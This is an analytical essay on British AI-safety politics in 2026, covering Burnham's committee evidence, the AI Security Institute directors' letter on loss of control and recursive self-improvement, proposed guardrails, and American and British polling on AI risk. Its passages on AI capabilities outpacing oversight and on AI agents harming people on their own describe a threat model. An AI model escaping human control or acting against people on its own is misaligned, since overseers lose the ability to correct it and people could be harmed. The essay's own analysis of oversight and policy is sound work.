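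From these premises the directors reach the conclusion that Burnham read aloud. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In the passages that Burnham and the newspapers quoted, they give no probability and do not mention extinction.

Their last point matters most for policy. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self 2026, *Burnham*). Sunak's plan to test models first and legislate later depended on the tests revealing the danger in time, and the directors of the institute he created to run those tests were now warning that the tests might not do so.

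Some reports made the letter sound more certain than it is. Reuters quoted the institute as saying that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript published by Byrne, this is Burnham's own comment after he finishes quoting. The headline *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) includes the word "soon", which is not in the sentences Burnham read out.

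Burnham told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, and he had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, a day before the date on the letter. The timing suggests that Downing Street knew the letter was coming and may have asked for it. That is an ordinary way for a government to prepare an announcement, and it doesn't make the scientists' assessment wrong. The letter's repeated admissions of uncertainty are a reason to trust the assessment, because a letter written purely to support a speech would have had fewer of them.

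### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, questions the prime minister a few times a year. On 30 November Liam Byrne, whose committee had reported on AI safety a fortnight earlier, asked Burnham about AI-assisted attacks and about systems "advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe". Burnham said he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI" and set out four principles, which his office called guardrails.

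The first is control at every level, so that AI does what people want and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is transparency, with developers open about what they know and quick to report incidents. The third is having independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, and Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the laboratories. The fourth is "AI for good", which he explained as getting the most benefit from the technology while keeping the models away from "bad actors".

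The first guardrail is hard to reconcile with the letter Burnham had just quoted. If there is no known method of ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, no frontier developer can fully meet the guardrail. Taken literally, it would require companies to stop building more capable models until such a method was found. Burnham did not propose this, so he presumably meant the principle as an aim. The G20 could agree on an aim more easily than on a strict requirement, and a company could more easily claim to be pursuing it.

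The second and third guardrails are much more practical, because a government could write them into law and check whether companies complied. The fourth leaves open who counts as a good actor. If it means developers should stop releasing the weights of their most capable models, it would put Britain in conflict with many researchers and smaller companies, as well as Chinese laboratories. It would also leave powerful models in fewer hands, which was one of the unions' complaints before Bletchley.

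Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee, which he would chair, on the opportunities and dangers of AI. He hoped the G20 would agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its Manchester summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI would offer its expertise to other countries and publish proposals for international standards before the G20's earlier meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the chair. The Straits Times reports that Burnham accepted the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. AISI's directors had warned in their letter that a sharp acceleration might begin before anyone had clear evidence of it.

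Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it was using AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace and the lack of guardrails, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. This doesn't quite answer Byrne's objection, because a company can sincerely want governments to intervene and still object to a particular rule that would make it publish something embarrassing or commercially useful.

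#### The attack on the benefits department

Burnham gave much of his attention to cyber-attacks, a more familiar danger. The week before, one had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and victims can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, so part of the increase may come from people looking harder for signs of AI use. To deal with cyber-attacks, the government had a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a review of every department's defences and a national action plan due on 9 December.

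When criminals or a hostile state use AI as a tool in an attack, that is misuse, and the people behind it are in full control of the system. The attack probably made MPs readier to listen to a warning about AI, but it is not evidence that AI will escape its makers' control. Stronger passwords and faster reporting would do little against the danger described in AISI's letter. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes how misuse and loss of control continued to be mixed up. Two days after the hearing, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", which would help if their bank went offline for a few days.

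### Burnham's words and Sunak's

Burnham called the institute that Sunak founded "a global asset". The two men's warnings differ in almost every detail, but each prime minister described a loss of control, reassured the public and relied partly on what AI companies had told him.

| | Sunak, October 2023 | Burnham, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" | The world is at a "tipping point" |
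| Worst outcome named | Human extinction | "Significant harm" |
| Official scientific advice | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat | A belief, held with high uncertainty, that AI could outpace control |
| Reassurance | Nothing to be "losing sleep over right now" | He did not speak "to alarm anybody" |
| Remedy | Testing by a new institute and no rush to regulate | An international compact, with standards from the institute |

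The advice had become considerably stronger. In 2023 officials could not rule out the danger, and by 2026 the institute's directors believed it could follow from what companies were already doing. But the prime minister was now willing to name only a milder outcome. Sunak had quoted a sentence about extinction while calling the risk remote, whereas Burnham treated the risk as close and spoke only of harm.

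There are at least two possible explanations for Burnham's choice of words. His advisers may have concluded that voters would take "losing control" more seriously than "extinction", which opponents had called science fiction for three years. Or he may have kept to what the letter supported, since a loss of control need not kill anyone. Either way, his evidence to the committee did not mention that some of the scientists and executives he was listening to fear the end of humanity.

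Neither Sunak nor Burnham proposed a law. In 2023 Sunak could say that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write one, and that his institute would work to understand it. Burnham's omission is harder to defend, because after three years of testing he had better evidence of the problem, and his manifesto had promised to legislate.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose. The institute keeps Britain informed about American and Chinese developers' work, and Taylor saw it treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Its position is difficult because it gets most of its knowledge from companies that can stop cooperating.

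Burnham's guardrails strengthen the case for giving AISI legal powers. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. AISI could do much of that checking, but under present law companies may refuse it access and keep incidents secret. The Commons committee had made the same complaint in its November report. Ministers could apply the second and third guardrails in the UK without waiting for the G20.

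Supporters of the voluntary arrangement have two good replies. First, if AISI gained a right to documents, it might lose the informal conversations through which it learns which documents to ask for. Second, a British law might not have prevented the September episode. If the White House asks an American company to hold back a model and a British minister demands to see it, the company will almost certainly obey the White House, which can do it more damage. Britain's only real threat would be to keep the finished product off the British market, which would also hurt British customers.

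The second reply is a strong argument against a power to see models before release, but a weaker one against other powers. Washington had asked for nothing that would conflict with a duty to report incidents in Britain, or with an Act that protected the institute without giving it power over anyone. The letter of 29 November shows why such protection might matter. The public read it because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. He could close or merge the institute by administrative decision, and a prime minister who disliked its directors' conclusion could have kept the letter unpublished.

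### Too weak, too alarmist or aimed at the wrong thing

A voluntary compact a year away falls well short of the ban that some legislators had asked for in September. They wanted superintelligence made illegal in Britain first and then abroad, but Burnham began with the international agreement, where he had least control over the result. His defenders can answer that a British ban would stop very little while the leading companies are in California and China. But Britain had often legislated before there was international agreement, as it did on carbon emissions in 2008, partly to show other countries that it was serious.

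The most powerful critic from the other side was Trump. ABC News contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of beating China in AI. Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" and credited it to Trump, who had used it to say that AI needed none except himself. This was a polite way to include an ally, but it did not narrow their disagreement. In Britain the complaint of alarmism had come from inside the government, when Narayan spoke of doomerism in Westminster. By the end of November Burnham was saying much of what the supposed doomers had said. He may have been addressing Narayan as much as the public when he insisted that he did not want to "create a sense that all is doom".

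Breese, writing before the letter, thought the government could not decide which risks its rules should address. She described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI was already doing, such as damage to people's mental health and a false intelligence report that could have escalated into war. This is a fair description of Narayan's autumn, but some measures would help with both kinds of risk. Incident reporting and independent tests would help with loss of control and also with cases like the false report, where people relied on a system they could not check. They would do much less about depression among heavy chatbot users, which needs different rules.

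### Where the parties stand

Labour's leadership accepts that people could lose control of AI and rejects a ban on superintelligence. Sobel and McDonnell disagree with it on the ban. The party has not formally withdrawn its promise of binding regulation, so Labour MPs who want a law can still claim to be loyal to the party.

The Conservatives are divided too. Lord Markham, speaking for the party in the Lords in January, opposed stopping the development of superintelligence because hostile countries might then build it first. In September Goldsmith and other Conservatives signed the letter asking for such a stop. Two Conservative MPs also sat on the committee that criticised the voluntary system. The party would find it awkward to attack the institute, which its own government founded, but it could easily attack Labour for breaking its promise.

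Davey's question shows that the Liberal Democrat leader cared whether AISI could see the models it was supposed to test, and his party's technology spokesperson had earlier proposed a new AI safety agency. Both suggest that the party favours stronger oversight. Some Liberal Democrats signed the September letter, but their signatures do not commit the party to a ban.

Stan also lists Scottish National Party politicians among the signatories, and five of the party's MPs had backed ControlAI's earlier statement. All four Green MPs elected in 2024 signed that statement too, and it is still the clearest evidence of their party's position. Its demand was for binding rules on the most powerful systems, so their signatures do not show whether the party would support Sobel's prohibition, and one Green peer had doubted much of the talk about human-level AI.

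Reform UK's position is the hardest to establish. It left AI out of its 2024 manifesto, none of its MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, and Stan does not name it among the parties represented in September. This is weak evidence of opposition, since a party can stay away from a campaign because it disagrees, has not been asked or is busy with something else.

The reports by Self, Reuters and the Associated Press on the day of Burnham's evidence quote no opposition politicians. These reports were written within hours, and the opposition parties may well have responded later. Four days afterwards, the title of PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) implied that the divisions were still forming.

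## 2023 to 2026: what voters of different parties think

American voters in both parties worry about AI. Republicans worried more than Democrats in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats worried more. Liberals have become much more worried since 2023 that AI might end humanity, while conservatives have not. There is less British evidence, and it mostly concerns everyday uses of AI.

### The American party gap reverses

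Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan pollster, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the answers of 5,023 adults polled in June 2025 and compares them with earlier years. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports the answers of 3,488 adults polled in June 2026. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

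YouGov (2026), which polls people who have signed up to an online panel, asked at the end of May and again in late July whether AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. A week before that poll, YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

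| Source | Date of poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% |
| Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Roser | June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
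| Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

On Pew's question, concern fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten points among Democrats, turning a Republican lead of 13 points into a Democratic lead of seven. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 is an obvious partial explanation, since he promotes AI and his supporters may have come to trust it more. But concern among Democrats had already risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, while Joe Biden was president.

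The gap between the parties on whether AI is moving too fast seems to have grown over the summer of 2026, from five points to 12 and then 22. The last figure comes from a different pollster, and an ordinary national poll includes so few Republicans that their result can move several points by chance. Still, the direction is the same as in Pew's figures. The parties differ more in how strongly they feel than in which side they take. Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but fewer than a third call its risks very serious.

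On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so ideology does not match party exactly, but this is good evidence that a political divide on extinction has opened where there was hardly any.

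The gap between liberals and conservatives opened because liberals changed their minds. Conservatives are about as worried as they were when Rishi Sunak was planning his summit, so the figures don't show a conservative backlash against the idea of existential risk.

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. That total of 73 per cent limits how partisan the answers can be. If Republicans and people who lean towards them make up 45 per cent of adults, then even if every other American were concerned, the remaining 18 points would have to come from this group, or two in five of its members. The true share is probably well above that, since many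 Democrats and independents surely said they were not concerned.

Party also explains little about who worries. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. All the personal characteristics in its analysis together accounted for only 8 per cent of the differences between people. These findings are compatible with the gaps in the table, because two large groups can differ by seven points while views vary widely within each.

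### How the wording changes the answer

The YouGov poll of April 2023 suggested that nearly half of Americans were worried about AI ending humanity. Eleven days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check that result. It asked which threat was most likely to cause human extinction. About 4 per cent chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four threats it named.

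Both results can be right because the polls asked different questions. A woman might think that AI has a 2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and that nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance. She could truthfully tell YouGov that AI concerns her, then choose nuclear war when Rethink Priorities lets her pick only one threat. If everyone thought as she does, YouGov would find that everyone was concerned about AI, and Rethink Priorities would find that nobody ranked it first.

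People may also interpret the question about concern differently, with some answering how bad extinction would be and others how likely it is. Even from someone who thinks extinction will never happen, "not at all concerned" sounds callous. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72 per cent said they worried about AI little or not at all. That is hard to reconcile with 46 per cent being concerned that AI will kill everyone, unless many of the 46 per cent were thinking about how bad extinction would be.

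Asking about likelihood removes some of this ambiguity. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 per cent for nuclear weapons and 67 per cent for a world war. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August survey in which 1,128 adult citizens could choose up to three likely causes. Nuclear war again came first, with 55 per cent.

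YouGov's 46 per cent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in 2026 are hard to compare because the questions were worded differently. YouGov's wording was that AI "will cause the end" of humanity, while Quinnipiac's was that future systems "could potentially threaten" its survival, which is much easier to agree with. Roser goes slightly too far in taking the 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, since Quinnipiac asked about concern. Concern has probably risen, but when YouGov repeated its question, the figure had risen 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, so the national increase is likely to be smaller than the 27-point gap between the two polls.

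Quinnipiac's question also didn't specify how AI might threaten survival. When its pollsters asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. Many of the 73 per cent may have been thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments. But most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month.

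### What Americans want done

Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. Given four options, 47 per cent wanted the companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

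These answers suggest much wider support for compulsory testing, as in Josh Hawley's bill, than for a halt of the kind Bernie Sanders proposed. Even the 30 per cent chose an option that ends once the systems have been evaluated, not a permanent ban. An opponent of Hawley's bill could point out that people accept slower progress more easily when nobody tells them what they would have to give up. Support would probably fall if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead, but it would have to fall a very long way to reach 50 per cent.

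### Britain: values, parties and an institute few people discuss

The most careful British study is *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes series. It compared the most left-wing third of a national panel, judged by political values, with the most right-wing third, nearly 1,080 people in each. Respondents were asked what would make them more comfortable with AI technologies being used, and could choose as many of eight answers as they liked. On the left, 76 per cent chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest, and 58 per cent chose approval by a government regulator. The figures on the right were 70 and 55 per cent.

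The gap was wider between people with libertarian views, 77 per cent of whom chose laws, and people with authoritarian views, 67 per cent of whom did. Income and digital skills were more closely related to these answers than political values were. Across the whole public, support for laws had risen from 62 per cent in the previous survey to 72 per cent.

The survey results are good evidence that regulating AI does not divide the British public by ideology in the way that, for example, taxing wealth does. They are much weaker evidence of attitudes to extreme risk, because the survey covered eight uses of AI, including cancer scans, welfare decisions and driverless cars, and respondents could tick a box for "laws" without having to give anything up.

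Sippy and colleagues also scored each use of AI from minus 3, where concern far outweighs benefit, to plus 3. For deciding who qualifies for welfare, the left averaged minus 0.6 and the right plus 0.2. For police facial recognition, the left averaged 0.8 and the right 1.5. The averages were almost identical for large language models, the technology closest to frontier AI, at 0.3 and 0.4. The left and right seem to disagree more about the state using AI to make decisions about citizens than about chatbots.

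People's values also don't fully predict how they vote. Right-wing people in Sippy and colleagues' study were more positive than left-wing people about nearly every use of AI, but More in Common's *Britons’ attitudes towards technology* found that Conservative and Reform UK voters were particularly likely to think technological change was happening too fast. A majority of the whole public thought so too. These two British findings seem to conflict, perhaps because Sippy and colleagues' left-right scale mainly measures economic views, and many Reform supporters are left-wing about big business.

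Labour voters are the heaviest users of AI assistants, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, and frequent users are more optimistic about the technology. Labour voters may still worry that AI could cause human extinction. In YouGov's American poll on nine causes of extinction, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them.

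These three British publications contain no findings on extinction, a ban on superintelligence or the AI Security Institute, so we can't learn from them whether Labour, Conservative or Reform voters would support Alex Sobel's bill. We know how the institute has been received almost entirely from politicians, officials, companies and campaigners. Peers from several parties have praised it, but those parties' voters may not value it or have heard of it. A minister who wanted to close it would risk an argument in Parliament and some bad headlines, but there is no sign so far that voters would be angry.

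A poll about the AI Security Institute would need careful design, because many people would no doubt approve of it based on its name alone. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion on it. A useful survey would first ask people whether they had heard of the institute, then describe what it does, and then ask whether they would want to keep it if the money could go to hospitals instead.

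### Agreement and importance

Agreement is the share of people who take a given side on a question. Importance is how much the question matters to them compared with other things they want, for instance when they choose between candidates. For years, over 80% of Americans have told pollsters that every gun buyer should undergo a background check, but Congress has not required it, partly because opponents are more likely to base their vote on the issue.

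*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. About as many adults said the same of protecting workers. People rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important, so the poll doesn't show how they would rank these goals.

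In an interview, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody, and said people related to it. But his main concern was losing his job to a self-driving truck. He would presumably count as concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, but he would probably be more interested in a candidate who promised to protect truck drivers than in one who promised to prevent extinction.

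British voters' priorities look similar. More in Common found that voters of all parties gave top priority to protecting children from online harm. They thought developing "world-leading AI" mattered less and that their leaders had given it too much attention. This helps explain why Kanishka Narayan, when asked about superintelligence, preferred to talk about intimate images and social media.

In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans. When AP-NORC also offered "neither" and "both equally", 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side was better. Without those extra options, the Fox News poll counted many undecided or disillusioned people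 as favouring a party.

Concern about AI can change an election result only if it changes how people vote. A worried Democrat who already planned to vote Democratic won't vote differently because of it, and a worried Republican has little reason to switch if both parties seem equally unreliable on AI. That could change quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American political magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make voters care more about AI. Another speaker compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans wasn't clear until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

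### What happens if party leaders take sides

A party cue is a signal of a party's or its leader's position, which voters may then adopt. The polls above can't isolate the effect of these cues. Republicans may have become less worried because Trump likes AI, or because they started using it and found it helpful. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to tell a randomly chosen group the party's position and compare their answers with those of people who weren't told.

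In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. Students who didn't know what the parties thought judged it by their own principles, with liberals preferring the generous one. Those who were told which party backed it mostly followed their party, whatever the plan contained, and denied that this had influenced them. John Bullock found weaker party effects in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When he gave people a reasonable amount of detail about a health policy, the detail affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did.

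Neither experiment was about AI, so their effect sizes can't be applied to it. They do suggest that cues could strongly influence opinion on AI, because few voters know what a frontier model is or what licensing one would involve. A leader's position would have the most influence on such technical questions, and less on a simple aim that people already have an opinion about, such as keeping machines under human control.

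Trump's public opposition to a slowdown offers a test of how far party leaders can move their voters' opinions on AI. The share of Republicans who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly fell by ten points between early June and late July 2026. His influence probably did not cause the whole fall, and even if it did, most Republicans still disagreed with him. In September, AP-NORC found that 54 per cent of Republicans thought development was too fast. The test is imperfect because Republicans were also hearing from Hawley and Steve Bannon, who wanted tougher rules. A united leadership might have moved opinion further.

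How much Americans trust a particular AI regulator already depends heavily on their party. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats did. Among Democrats, 54 per cent trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans. If a future Democratic president proposed a strong AI regulator and Republican leaders united against it, many Republican voters would probably turn against it too, while still saying that AI was moving too fast. Sippy and colleagues cite earlier American studies in which conservatives similarly tended to see AI as risky but opposed government oversight of it.

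In Britain, a leader who mocked Andy Burnham's warning would be taking more of a risk. Conservative and Reform voters are the most inclined to think technology is changing too fast, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that even a few headlines about catastrophe could raise concern. Reform could more easily attack the people giving the warning. More in Common found that Reform supporters trusted every institution it asked about less than other voters did, so they might well reject a warning from government scientists even if they shared the fear behind it.
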